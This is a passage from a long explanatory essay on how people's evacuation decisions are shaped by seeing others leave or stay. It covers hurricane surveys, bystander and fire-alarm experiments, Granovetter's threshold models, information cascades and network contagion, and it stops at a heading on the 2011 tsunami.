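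The best evidence that people overlook social influence comes from research on energy use. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians. Respondents' beliefs about how much energy other people conserved predicted their own conservation better than the other beliefs in the survey, yet they rated other people's behaviour as the least important reason to conserve. All of Manski's objections would apply to this correlation alone, since people may assume that others are like themselves. But in a follow-up field experiment, messages about what others did changed behaviour more than messages giving other reasons to conserve, and people again rated them the least motivating.

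Evacuees may be similarly unaware of what influences them. Official warnings are the best predictor of evacuation, yet Huang cites surveys in which only about 20% of coastal residents in the Carolinas said they relied on them. If people underrate even official warnings, their failure to mention neighbours is weak evidence that neighbours didn't influence them. But a family deciding whether to abandon its house thinks much harder than one deciding whether to save electricity, and may know its own reasons better. Some people also acknowledge the influence of others. In another survey Huang cites, 52% said they would be likely to evacuate if they saw peers leaving.

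### Imagined hurricanes

Some researchers describe an imaginary storm and ask people what they would do. In principle this avoids the reflection problem, because the researchers can randomly choose who reads that the neighbours are leaving. But they learn only what people say they would do.

Huang and colleagues found similar effects in real and hypothetical hurricanes for 10 of the 17 variables they could compare. In Huang's earlier version, official warnings had an average correlation with leaving of .36 in real storms but only .15 in imagined ones, while the correlation for hurricane intensity was .07 in real storms and .31 in imagined ones. People seem to react more to official warnings in a real storm and more to the storm's category when reading a scenario. None of the hypothetical studies in that version reported a correlation for seeing peers leave, so the agreement on other variables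 doesn't show whether peers' departures have similar effects in real and imagined storms.

In 1997 Ruch and Schumann predicted that 89% of people in an area of Texas would evacuate, but only 29% did when Hurricane Bret struck in 1999. The comparison may be unfair, because people had little reason to leave until late. According to the National Weather Service, on the evening of 20 August forecasters still expected Bret to come ashore in Mexico, about 150 miles south of Brownsville, Texas. They extended the hurricane warning up the Texas coast to Baffin Bay early the next morning, when Bret was still a Category 1 storm. The low evacuation rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were wrong when they said they would flee a major hurricane heading straight for them.

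*Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior* (Whitehead, 2003) provides a fairer test because it followed the same households from intention to action. In January 1999, interviewers asked 1,029 households on the North Carolina coast what they would do in a hurricane of a randomly chosen category. After Hurricanes Dennis and Floyd later that year, the interviewers reached 565 of those households again. The first answers implied that 22% would leave for a storm like Dennis, and 14% did. For Floyd, they implied that 31% would leave if people thought of it as a Category 3 storm, and 34% did. If people thought of it as a Category 4, its strength on approach, the prediction was about 14 points too high.

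Whitehead concluded that intentions have some predictive value, but acknowledged that a forecast is easier to fit when the result is already known. These households had been through Hurricane Bonnie only months before the first interview, so they could base their answers on a recent decision. The study shows that people's stated intentions can roughly predict how many of them will leave. Whitehead did not ask about neighbours, and the predicted total could easily be right even if people were wrong about what would persuade them.

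### Shocks that reach only the friends

Flood insurance researchers have used a better method, looking for events that affect a household's friends but not the household itself. Hu (2022), in *Social interactions and households' flood insurance decisions*, found that households bought 1–5% more flood insurance when friends who lived far away were exposed to floods or to campaigns promoting insurance. A distant flood doesn't endanger the household's own home, so shared danger is an unlikely explanation. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, is also unlikely, because the friends were just as similar before the flood, when purchases had not yet risen.

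Xu and Box-Couillard (2022), in *Social Learning about Climate Risks*, applied a similar idea to whole US counties, using Facebook friendships to measure the ties between them. They found that the floods from Hurricanes Harvey and Irma raised insurance take-up in counties with social connections to the flooded areas. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in closely connected counties with the change in less connected ones, which cancels out anything that affects the whole country equally, such as television coverage.

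These designs provide good evidence that people influence each other, but not necessarily that they copy each other. When a friend's basement floods, the friend hasn't done anything to copy, so the influence is contextual in Manski's terms. Rickard, who studies why households insure or elevate their homes, treats news of floods passed along social networks as information about risk. Veigel (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take-Up*, likewise describes the effect Hu found as one of spreading information and drawing attention. The insurance campaigns come closer to testing imitation because they affect what friends buy, though friends may also pass on the campaign's arguments. Buying insurance is also slow and almost invisible to neighbours, so the 1–5% figure is weak evidence of how people respond to seeing a car loaded with suitcases.

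Blume, Brock and colleagues review several other methods that economists use for data on groups. One is to measure how much groups differ. On streets like Mill Street, a few chance departures would set off others, so evacuation rates should vary more from street to street than they do among streets like River Street. Unmeasured differences in flood risk would also increase this variation, so the method works only where researchers know the local flood risk very well.

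An adequate evacuation study would have to record, before the storm, which households can see each other or talk regularly, and then log departures as they happen. It would also need something that makes some households leave without directly affecting the rest. Evacuation zone boundaries are a promising but imperfect option. Households just outside a zone may see neighbours across the street leave under orders, but they also hear about the order and may take it as a warning to themselves.

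Randomly offering households free hotel rooms would give cleaner evidence of whether neighbours' departures cause evacuation. Where evacuation is voluntary and the county can't afford to help everyone, it could offer rooms to a random half of the households on some streets and to nobody on others. Researchers would then compare evacuation among the households without an offer on the two kinds of street. They would also need to know whether these households had heard about the rooms, since a neighbour leaving for a free hotel is poor evidence that the storm is dangerous. Asking the households before landfall how dangerous they thought the storm was would help separate informational influence from the practical effects of an emptier street.

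Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the offer raises a household's own chance of leaving by 30 points and *b* is 0.3. With half the street receiving offers, the direct rise averages 15 points, and the multiplier raises this to about 21. Households without an offer would see their chance of leaving rise by 0.3 × 21, or about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 1,000 households without an offer on each kind of street. That means roughly 3,000 households altogether, and more in practice, because households on the same street have much else in common.

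## Why groups delay together in fires and alarms

Fire alarms are much easier to experiment with than hurricanes. Researchers can randomly choose who sits with whom, set off the alarm without warning and see who leaves. This avoids the reflection problem and homophily, which make the hurricane surveys hard to interpret. These experiments show fairly clearly that one person's behaviour changes what another does, and that this influence often stops people from leaving.

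### A room filling with smoke

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had people wait in a room that gradually filled with smoke, and recorded whether anyone reported it. Of the people who waited alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they waited with two people who secretly worked for the experimenters, ignored the smoke and stayed where they were. When three ordinary participants waited together, someone reported it in 38% of the groups.

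That last figure is worse than it looks, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each member had behaved as people did alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ = 98%.

For the figure to fall to 38%, each member's chance of reporting the smoke must have been only about 15%, not far above the 10% for people sitting with two actors.

The actors' condition shows that people will follow others' inaction when experimenters have arranged it. In the groups of three, the inaction arose without any such arrangement. Most members would presumably have gone for help if they had been alone, but together they somehow kept one another in the room. This middle condition is the most important one because nobody in a real fire has instructions to look unconcerned.

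### How worried people reassure each other

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly infer from each other's behaviour that the others do not. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described an early case in 1931. According to the review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), they found that most white fraternity members did not personally object to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to keep them out because they thought the other members objected.

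Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen, in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, give a stricter definition with four conditions. In a fire alarm, everyone would privately believe that there is danger, believe that all the others think there is none, act as if there were none, and take the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what they think. The last two conditions exclude ordinary misconceptions, such as those of new students who dislike drinking and assume, from a welcome pack full of party invitations, that everyone else in the building enjoys it. Real alarms rarely fit the strict version, because people are more often unsure than convinced. But the definition does rule out the actors' condition, because the actors knew about the smoke and weren't mistaken about anyone. That leaves only the groups of three as a possible case of pluralistic ignorance.

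People who are hiding their own worry don't suspect the others of doing the same, and the 2023 review gives two reasons for this. One is the "illusion of transparency", which is people's tendency to overestimate how visible their feelings are to others. A frightened man thinks he looks frightened, sees that nobody else does, and concludes that he is the only one who is afraid. The other reason is that people explain the same behaviour differently in themselves and in others. In one experiment, confused participants who said they had been too embarrassed to ask for help thought that the others hadn't asked because they understood.

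Bjerring and colleagues argue that perfectly rational people could end up in this position, because behaviour is usually a good guide to belief. Suppose a woman in the smoky room thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire. She also thinks that someone who had noticed a real fire would sit still only a quarter of the time, while someone who saw nothing wrong would always sit still. Seeing two companions sit still then multiplies the odds of a fire by ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, so she should lower her estimate from 50% to about 6%. This reasoning is sound if the other two have made up their minds. If they are sitting still only because they are watching her, their stillness is almost no evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at about 50%.

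Rendsvig (2014), in *Pluralistic ignorance in the bystander effect*, formally models bystanders and calls those who observe others when in doubt "Hesitators". "First Responders" step in once they believe there has been an accident. If everyone in a room is a Hesitator, they have nobody to learn from.

The woman's estimate is a case of informational influence, but normative influence probably matters too. Latané and Darley thought that nobody in a crowd wants to be the first to "cry 'Wolf!'", so people put on a calm face while they decide what to do, and the others see that calm face.

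### Other reasons for sitting still

People may also do nothing because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied this with New York University students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, so they couldn't see each other and misread each other's calm. Each student heard another student apparently having a seizure, but all the other voices were recordings. Among students who thought that they alone could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

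The two experiments can be compared by the chance that at least one person would act. If each of five listeners had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, at least one would do so 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of the time. That is almost the same as for a single listener, though help would come more slowly, so diffusion of responsibility roughly cancelled the advantage of numbers. In the smoky room, going from one person to three cut the chance of any report from 75% to 38%. Diffusion of responsibility may have contributed, since one report is enough for everybody, but something else seems to have lowered the chance further, most likely the sight of the others' calm. The comparison is rough because the emergencies were different and the 31% figure comes from only 13 students.

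Neither experiment shows that crowds generally do nothing. Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. These conflicts are much less ambiguous than smoke or an alarm bell.

Diffusion of responsibility is also a poor explanation for why people stay in their seats during an alarm. One person can call the fire brigade for a whole building, but nobody can walk out for someone else. At most, people may rely on others to find out whether the fire is real.

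Normalcy bias, the tendency to read danger as normal, can affect people who are alone. It may be why a quarter of the people who were alone in the smoky room didn't report the smoke. It can't explain why people in company reported it so much less often, unless company strengthens the bias. But it could start a group's delay, because a few seconds of private disbelief look like calm to everyone else.

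Some groups are calm for good reason. Office workers who have all read an email about Tuesday's alarm test are right to keep working, and a visitor who copies them is right to stay. But the visitor can't tell this group from one in which everyone is secretly worried. An anonymous poll could distinguish the two, because the office workers would say they weren't concerned. Researchers can hardly poll people during an alarm, so most of the evidence is about who leaves and reveals little about what people were thinking.

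### Experiments with alarms

Kinateder and Warren (2016) ran what seems to be the most useful of these experiments, reported in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*. They told 150 people that the study was about visual attention and head movements, and gave them pairs of images to match. After ten minutes the fire alarm went off. A third of the participants were alone, a third had a companion who glanced at the alarm and carried on with the task, and a third had a companion who looked at the alarm and walked out. Half of each group did this in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy, where any companion was computer-generated.

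Overall, 38 of the 50 people whose companion left also went to the exit, compared with 26 of the 50 who were alone and 9 of the 50 whose companion stayed. The totals and odds ratios that Kinateder and Warren report imply the following counts for each room.

| Companion | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Walks out | 23 of 25 (92%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| None | 17 of 25 (68%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
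| Stays | 3 of 25 (12%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

A companion who walked out raised the share of people leaving by 24 percentage points in both rooms. A companion who stayed lowered it by 56 points in the real room but by only 12 in the virtual one. The imbalance in the real room is partly because the share started at 68% and couldn't rise by more than 32 points. The virtual results need more caution, since 68% of the people there thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real room.

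Afterwards the participants rated how much danger they had felt. The ratings didn't differ reliably between people whose companion had stayed and people whose companion had left, and they didn't predict who went to the exit. This is roughly what one would expect if people stayed despite being worried. But the difference in ratings between the two groups was fairly close to statistical significance, and nobody asked the participants what they thought their companion believed, which pluralistic ignorance also involves.

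A much smaller experiment at Purdue University had a similar result. In *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence*, Adetooto, Woo and colleagues (2026) had 22 participants write about a frightening memory for 12 minutes, then set off an alarm while a confederate either left or stayed seated. The confederate's behaviour predicted who left, but participants' bodily arousal, measured by wrist sensors, did not. The odds of leaving when the confederate stayed were 0.045 times the odds when the confederate left.

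*Impact of Negative Emotion and Social Influence on Pre-Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025) also describes 22 participants, a fear exercise and an alarm, so the two papers probably report one experiment. In the 2025 abstract, Adetooto and colleagues wrote that people with a passive companion were "95.4% less likely to evacuate". This seems to refer to odds. The 2026 model implies that about 77% of people left when the confederate left and about 13% when the confederate stayed, so the probability fell by roughly 83%. With so few people, even that is very uncertain. At the weak end of the 95% confidence interval, the share leaving when the confederate stayed would be 71%, which is hardly any effect. Nobody faced the alarm alone, so the experiment can't show whether a confederate who left encouraged people to leave or one who stayed discouraged them.

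Field experiments are more realistic but harder to interpret. Nilsson and Johansson (2009) analysed unannounced evacuations of a cinema in *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation*. Their results suggest that people were influenced more by those sitting near them than by those further away, and that others' behaviour mattered more when the alarm was unclear or uninformative.

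The reflection problem also applies here, because people in neighbouring seats share a location as well as a view of each other. Galea, Deere and colleagues (2017), in *Evacuation Response Behaviour of Occupants in a Large Theatre*, studied an unannounced evacuation of 1,200 people near the end of a live performance in Kent. Response times were related to how near people were to the aisles leading to the exits. A row might therefore stand up together because of where it is, even if nobody is copying anyone. Location is a weaker explanation for the finding about unclear alarms, because the seating is the same whether or not the alarm is clear.

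Tunnel fires are a particular worry because people tend to feel safe in their cars. Kinateder (2012) recounts in *Social Influence in Emergency Situations* that 27 of the victims of the 1999 Mont Blanc Tunnel fire never left their vehicles. Drivers who looked around would have seen other people sitting in cars, which may have influenced them to stay, but they may equally have stayed because they trusted their vehicles or didn't grasp how fast the smoke was coming.

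In *Social influence in a virtual tunnel fire* (2014), Kinateder and colleagues repeatedly placed 40 people in a smoke-filled virtual tunnel with a visible emergency exit. Participants were less likely to head for the exit when a virtual person stood still or walked the other way. An earlier study by the same group found no sign that a virtual co-driver affected whether people left their car, so the effect doesn't appear in every setup.

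### When one person gets up

Kinateder and Warren's experiment is good evidence that one person leaving can prompt another to leave. They suggest that training some people to leave promptly would therefore also help those near them. The departure must clearly be a response to the alarm. In the experiment, the confederate looked at the alarm, turned and was out of the door in about ten seconds. The cinema results suggest that the person leaving should also be close by, and that their departure will matter most when the alarm gives little information.

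But the companion who walked out was the only other person in the room, so participants never had to choose between following one person who left and staying with several others, as people usually would in an office or a cinema. Whether one departure is enough in those settings depends on people's thresholds, the number or share of others who must act before they do. Participants who left also took about as long to start moving whether their companion had left, stayed or never been there.

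People who are already moving can also influence where others go. Comunale, Kinateder and Warren (2017) gave people in a virtual fire a choice between a familiar exit and an unfamiliar one. Most preferred the familiar exit, but the preference disappeared when virtual neighbours headed for the unfamiliar one. In a real tunnel experiment in Gothenburg in 2006, Frantzich, Nilsson and colleagues stopped 29 unsuspecting drivers and passengers behind a staged accident and fire. Other people's behaviour seemed to affect both the decision to leave and the choice of exit, and several people had started to leave before the alarm sounded at two and a half minutes. This influence can be harmful when the person in front goes the wrong way, as when the figure in the virtual tunnel walked away from the exit.

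### Friends, families and colleagues

Most participants in these experiments were students sitting with strangers, but people in real fires are often with family or colleagues. They might be less afraid of looking foolish in front of people they know, and more willing to ask "Is that smoke?"

Latané and Rodin tested this with a staged accident at Columbia University in 1969, which the textbook page *bystander apathy* describes alongside the seizure experiment. Students heard a woman in the next room apparently fall and hurt herself. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help. Somebody helped in 40% of the pairs of strangers and 70% of the pairs of friends. If each person in a pair had been as likely to help as someone alone, somebody would have helped in 91% of pairs, so friendship seems to have removed only part of the inhibition. The study also measured helping rather than evacuation, and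 friends who are quick to help a stranger may still be slow to leave a building.

Evidence on evacuation itself is less encouraging. In *Effect of Social Groups on Evacuation Dynamics* (2015), people who evacuated a room in social groups took longer to start moving than people who evacuated as individuals. *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations*, a review of evacuation models, suggests some likely reasons. People who have lost sight of group members tend to look for them, and in ambiguous situations people seek information mainly from those they know or see as part of their group. A family may therefore wait for its slowest member, and a calm colleague may be more reassuring than a calm stranger. According to the review, strangers in an emergency also often come to see themselves as a group and help each other, so the contrast with the laboratory may be smaller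 than it first appears.

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 is the best-documented case of colleagues delaying. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed survivors from both towers as part of its investigation. Many had spent the first minutes talking to people around them, collecting belongings, and looking for or helping colleagues before heading for the stairs. Much of this was milling, and people who openly discuss what has happened are not hiding their concern from each other. Pluralistic ignorance may still have contributed to the delay on some floors, but it is hard to tell from interviews held long afterwards what people assumed their colleagues were thinking.

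Some of those who stayed were also following instructions. Shortly before the second plane struck, an announcement in the south tower said the building was secure and people could return to their offices. The role of fear is also unclear. Kinateder and Warren cite two studies of this evacuation whose findings seem to contradict each other on whether people's sense of risk affected their decision to leave. Both studies relied on survivors, so the data exclude people who died because they delayed.

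## How one departure can lead to many, or to none

When the first household on a street evacuates, dozens of others may still be at home. Whether any of them follow depends on their thresholds, meaning how many other households each one needs to see leave before it leaves too.

### A hundred households

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another. His main example was a crowd that might riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others make it, including when to walk out of a boring lecture. It applies equally well to a street of 100 households before a hurricane.

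Suppose one household on a street has a threshold of 0, so it will leave even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The household with threshold 0 leaves, which is enough for the household with threshold 1 to leave. Those two departures are enough for the household with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 households have left.

If the household with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first household would still leave, but all the others would stay because they need to see at least two departures and would have seen only one. The two streets differ in only one household's threshold, and their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51, but all 100 households leave the original street and only one leaves the changed street.

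Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members are like from what the group does. A reporter who visited the two streets afterwards might well make this mistake and describe the first as cautious and the second as stubborn. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a more extreme case, a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. On such a street, every household would leave if one other did, but none leaves because none will go first.

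The general rule uses the distribution of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of households with a threshold of *x* or less, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has left by hour *t*. An hour later, everyone whose threshold *r*(*t*) has reached will have gone, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)].

Departures stop at the lowest *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. In Macy and Evtushenko's whole-number version, everyone leaves only if, for every *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* households have a threshold of *L* or less. On the first street, *L* + 1 households have such a threshold for every *L*, so after *L* households have left, one more is ready to leave. On the second street, the condition fails at *L* = 1 because only one household has a threshold of 1 or less.

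Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found similar jumps with a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, a measure of the thresholds' spread. As the standard deviation increases, the number of people who act rises gradually to about six. Once it passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because there are now just enough people with low thresholds to bring in the large group with thresholds near the average.

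Chance alone can also cause large differences in how many households leave each street. Suppose thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a large city, and each street has 100 households drawn at random. About 37% of streets will have nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody leaves. Another 14% will have one such household but none with a threshold of 1, so one household leaves. At most one household therefore leaves in more than half of the streets, while some other streets empty.

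Friendships also affect how many people act. If people give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, someone with a threshold of 50% may act when only 48 of 100 others have, provided enough of the 48 are friends. But in Granovetter's simulations, this weighting usually broke the chain in the evenly spaced group, and the most common result was that only one person acted.

In the simpler model of Mill Street, every ten extra departures eventually led to ten more. With thresholds, an extra departure may lead to dozens more or to none. If officials persuaded one more household to leave the street where no household has a threshold of 1, the other 98 would follow. But officials cannot tell which thresholds are missing on a street.

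Real people are also less exact than these households. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally act too early, hold back too long or change their minds, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew groups of 100 from a population at Granovetter's tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, action spread to almost everyone in a quarter of the groups and stalled in the rest. With the errors, it spread to almost everyone in practically all the groups within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted by mistake and brought the count up to the next person's threshold. A household that leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a wedding, could have the same effect on a street. But groups of ten remained unpredictable, and there may not be time for 25 rounds before a hurricane arrives.

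Macy and Evtushenko note that the 1978 article did not test the model on data, and their own results come from simulations. Thresholds would be hard to measure, because a household that was the tenth to leave may have had a threshold of nine, or it may have left because the evacuation order arrived just then.

### Ignoring one's own evidence

In Granovetter's model, households may wait for others for any reason. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) concentrates on informational influence. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence. The paper shows that perfectly rational people with no wish to conform would do this. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

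Suppose danger and safety are equally likely at first, and leaving needlessly is as bad as staying when there is danger. A household therefore leaves if it thinks the chance of danger is above 50%. Each household has its own evidence, such as the height of the creek behind the house, and this evidence is right three times out of four. Households decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not the evidence they had.

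The first household leaves if its evidence points to danger. The second can infer this evidence from the first's decision. If its own evidence also points to danger, it leaves too. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and it chooses at random whether to leave.

The third household has seen two departures, but its own evidence points to safety. The first departure multiplies the odds of danger by 3 (0.75/0.25). The second multiplies them by only 1.4 (0.875/0.625), because the second household may have left on the toss of a coin. The third household's own evidence then divides the odds by 3.

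| What a household knows | Odds of danger | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Two departures | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| Two departures, own evidence of safety | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| The same, plus a reassuring bulletin that is right 60% of the time | 0.93 to 1 | 48% |

At 58%, the third household leaves despite its own evidence. The fourth knows that the third would have left whatever it had seen, so it learns nothing new from the third departure. It makes the same calculation and leaves too, as does every household after it.

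If there is no danger, all of them have left for nothing. If the first two households are instead misled into staying, everyone stays through a dangerous storm. Bikhchandani and colleagues' formulas imply that a long line of such households settles on the wrong choice 19% of the time. A household that relied only on its own evidence would be wrong 25% of the time, so watching the neighbours helps a little. But if 100 households pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a million storms.

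A well-informed neighbour can make a street's decisions worse. If the first household's evidence is right 76% of the time and everyone knows this, the second household will always follow the first, and so will all the rest. Every household then relies on the first one's evidence and is wrong 24% of the time.

Such a cascade also breaks easily because it rests on so little information. The last row of the table adds a radio bulletin reporting that the area is safe. The bulletin is less reliable than a household's own evidence, but it is enough to keep a household that has seen signs of safety at home. It has the same effect after 1,000 departures as after two, because the last 998 added no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that comes from social pressure or practical advantage, which gets stronger as more people join in. Under that kind of conformity, a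 bulletin may correct a family's view of the storm without persuading it to stay after all its neighbors have left.

One suggested real case of a cascade reversing comes from a New Mexico village, where 60% of 84 growers had adopted a new hybrid corn by 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse, so two years later only 3% still used it. This is weak evidence that cascades are fragile, because eating the corn taught the villagers much more than a short bulletin could.

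Once a cascade has begun, another official bulletin can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal what they know themselves. But a vague bulletin issued before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, since early movers may follow it and reveal less of their own information. Repeated bulletins are safer. In one calculation with evidence that was right 75% of the time, the chance that the 1,000th person was in the correct cascade was 81% with no public information, 86% with an average of one release and 98% with an average of ten.

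Real evacuations differ from this model in three ways. The model makes a decision to stay as visible as a decision to leave, but on a real street staying is harder to see. The model also fixes the order of decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people who can choose when to decide have a reason to wait and learn from whoever goes first, which would leave neighbours watching each other, as in the smoky room. Finally, neighbours can talk. If they tell each other what they have seen, enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse the group's decision, so milling may prevent some of these mistakes.

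### One contact or several

A family can learn from a single phone call that a hurricane is coming, but may not leave until several other households have left. In 2007, the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy described this difference as one between simple and complex contagion. Simple contagion, such as the spread of a virus or a piece of news, requires only one contact, while complex contagion requires contact with several people who have already acted.

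The number of departures it takes to prompt a household to leave affects which networks spread an evacuation best. Suppose 100 houses stand around a ring road, each household watches the two nearest houses on each side, and two next-door households leave. If one departure is enough to prompt a household to leave, the evacuation spreads by two houses an hour in each direction and gets round the ring in about 25 hours. If it takes two departures, the evacuation spreads by one house an hour in each direction, so it still reaches everybody but takes about twice as long.

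Suppose some households pay less attention to their neighbours and more to a friend across town. If seeing one departure is enough to make a household leave, evacuation spreads faster, because the friend leaves and starts a second chain. But if it takes two, the friend sees only one and stays. The chain may also break in the original neighbourhood. If the household in the third house watches the second house but no longer the first, it sees only one departure and stays, and then the fourth household stays too. Centola and Macy concluded that long-distance ties, which spread news well, can hinder the spread of behaviour that needs reinforcement. Such behaviour spreads more easily between groups when several ties connect them.

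It isn't clear whether one departure is enough to prompt a household to evacuate or whether it takes several. In the Hurricane Isabel survey, evacuation rose most steeply once most neighbours had left. A need for several departures could explain this, but the greater danger on those streets could too.

### Models of evacuation

Hasan and Ukkusuri (2011), in *A threshold model of social contagion process for evacuation decision making*, applied thresholds to networks of relatives, friends and neighbours. They derived a condition for one departure to set off a large evacuation. If a household has *k* contacts, one departure is a share of 1/*k*, so it is enough to move the household only if its threshold is 1/*k* or less. Let *q* be the share of households that one departure would move. When everyone has the same number of contacts, the condition comes down to

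*q*(*k* − 1) > 1,

which means that each household that leaves must, on average, prompt more than one other to go. With six contacts each, more than a fifth of households must have a threshold of about 17% or less. With 11 contacts, only a tenth need to be so easily moved, but their thresholds must be 9% or less, because each departure is now a smaller share of what they see.

Hasan and Ukkusuri then simulated a population of two communities. Evacuation spread faster when there were more links between the communities, and fastest when people had as many links to the other community as to their own. This appears to conflict with Centola and Macy, but in one set of these runs people had six contacts on average and an average threshold of 10%, so one departure was enough for a typical household to leave, and evacuation spread much as news would. Extra links might not help if households needed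 to see two or three departures.

In another test, strong ties, those to relatives, counted three times as much as ties to other people. Evacuations were larger when more of the ties were strong, at least while the average threshold was below 15%. Hasan and Ukkusuri inferred that warnings sent through social media were unlikely to produce larger evacuations, but a three-to-one ratio that they chose themselves is weak support for that conclusion. The pattern also can't continue until all ties are strong, because households in the model respond to weighted shares, so a town with only strong ties would behave exactly like a town with only weak ones.

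Hasan and Ukkusuri assumed the thresholds, weights and networks in this model. They based the variation in people's number of contacts on survey research about whom people discuss important matters with, but did not fit any part of the model to evacuees' behaviour.

Urata and Hato (2017) fitted a model to records of evacuation in the Japanese city of Niihama during heavy rain in 2004. In their model, households dislike inequality between themselves and the people around them, both neighbours and people they know. Urata and Hato estimated the strength of this influence by finding the values that best accounted for each household's decision, given what the others did. They found that the data supported including other people's behaviour in the model, and that its influence varied across the area.

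Ohtake (2021), in *Can nudges save lives?*, notes that this kind of influence can discourage evacuation as well as encourage it, since people who sense danger may stay because those around them are staying. This may be the more common effect in much of Japan. Only 0.74% of people in Hiroshima Prefecture evacuated during the 2018 heavy rains, so almost anyone who looked outside would have seen neighbours at home. The Niihama estimates are better evidence than a simulation, but they come from one storm, and fitting a model to observed behaviour does not by itself remove the reflection problem.

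A more recent simulation produced a jump much like Granovetter's. Krisnanda, Chiong and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Property Recovery Incentives and Social Interaction on Self-Evacuation Decisions*, modelled 5,000 households that repeatedly compared their results with those of their contacts and tended to copy whoever was doing better. A chosen share of households, beginning with the best connected, started out intending to leave, and the rest had their starting intentions set at random. With no government payment to evacuees, adding one household to the chosen group, from 56.98% to 57% of the town, raised the final evacuation rate from 38.3% to 100%.

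The jump is probably less sharp than it appears in these figures. Each is an average of only five runs, and near the tipping point, runs with the same settings could end at either about 40% or 100%. When all the other households started out intending to stay, the rate rose gradually instead of jumping. Households could also change their minds without limit, and in one run they did so 35,158 times, which seems unrealistic with a storm approaching.

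Krisnanda and colleagues conclude that officials should prioritize well-connected "community influencers". This conclusion follows partly from their scoring rule, which adds up a household's results with all its contacts, so households with many contacts tend to score highly whatever they do. Without a payment, a household that leaves along with all nine of its contacts scores 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and one that stays while all four of its contacts leave scores 4 × 0.47 = 1.88. The household that leaves looks more worth copying, even though staying scores higher per contact.

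Hasan and Ukkusuri, by contrast, found that evacuation spread faster from a randomly chosen household than from the best-connected one. The two models therefore imply opposite answers about whom officials should persuade first, largely because of rules that the modellers chose. Krisnanda and colleagues adapted most of their values from an earlier study of typhoon evacuation and did not fit the model to a real event. Neither result is a good basis for policy until somebody tests it on real departures.

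### When too many people leave

Chains of departures can also lead people to leave when they would have been safer at home. Emergency planners use the term "shadow evacuation" for departures from areas that officials have not told people to leave. It seems to be common. In phone records from Hurricane Irma, a third of people in places without an evacuation order left home, though some may have had good reasons, such as living in a mobile home.

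The best-known example is Hurricane Rita in September 2005. Katrina had flooded New Orleans less than a month earlier, and for a time forecasters expected Rita to strike near Galveston as an extremely powerful storm. More than two million people left the Houston area and the nearby coast, many of them from inland neighbourhoods the storm surge could not have reached. Traffic backed up for around 100 miles, and people sat for many hours in severe heat as cars ran out of fuel. Rita then turned and came ashore near the Louisiana border. About 100 people died in the evacuation, far more than the wind and water killed. They included 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas.

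Seeing other people leave probably added to the traffic, but it is hard to say by how much. People in Houston had seen the same pictures from New Orleans and heard the same forecasts, so many households might have left even without seeing their neighbours go. The evacuation as a whole looks excessive only in hindsight, because people on the coast were right to act on the forecast they had. The avoidable harm came mainly from inland households using the roads at the same time.

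Simple threshold models leave out crowding, since every departure in them makes the remaining households more willing to leave. Krisnanda and colleagues include it. In their model, without a payment, leaving is worth 0.4 for each contact who stays but only 0.3 for each contact who also leaves. This difference should in principle slow an evacuation before too many people leave, but a family can see cars leaving its street well before it hears that traffic has stopped 50 miles away, so it may see a reason to leave hours before it learns of a reason to stay. By then the inland families are on the road, and a family on the coast that hears about the jam may decide to stay.

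Telling inland households that the surge cannot reach their street might keep many of them at home, but the message would have to come early, because it can't clear a motorway that is already full. It would also be bad advice for anyone whose house might not withstand the wind.

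## How the sight of others running shaped escape from the 2011 tsunami

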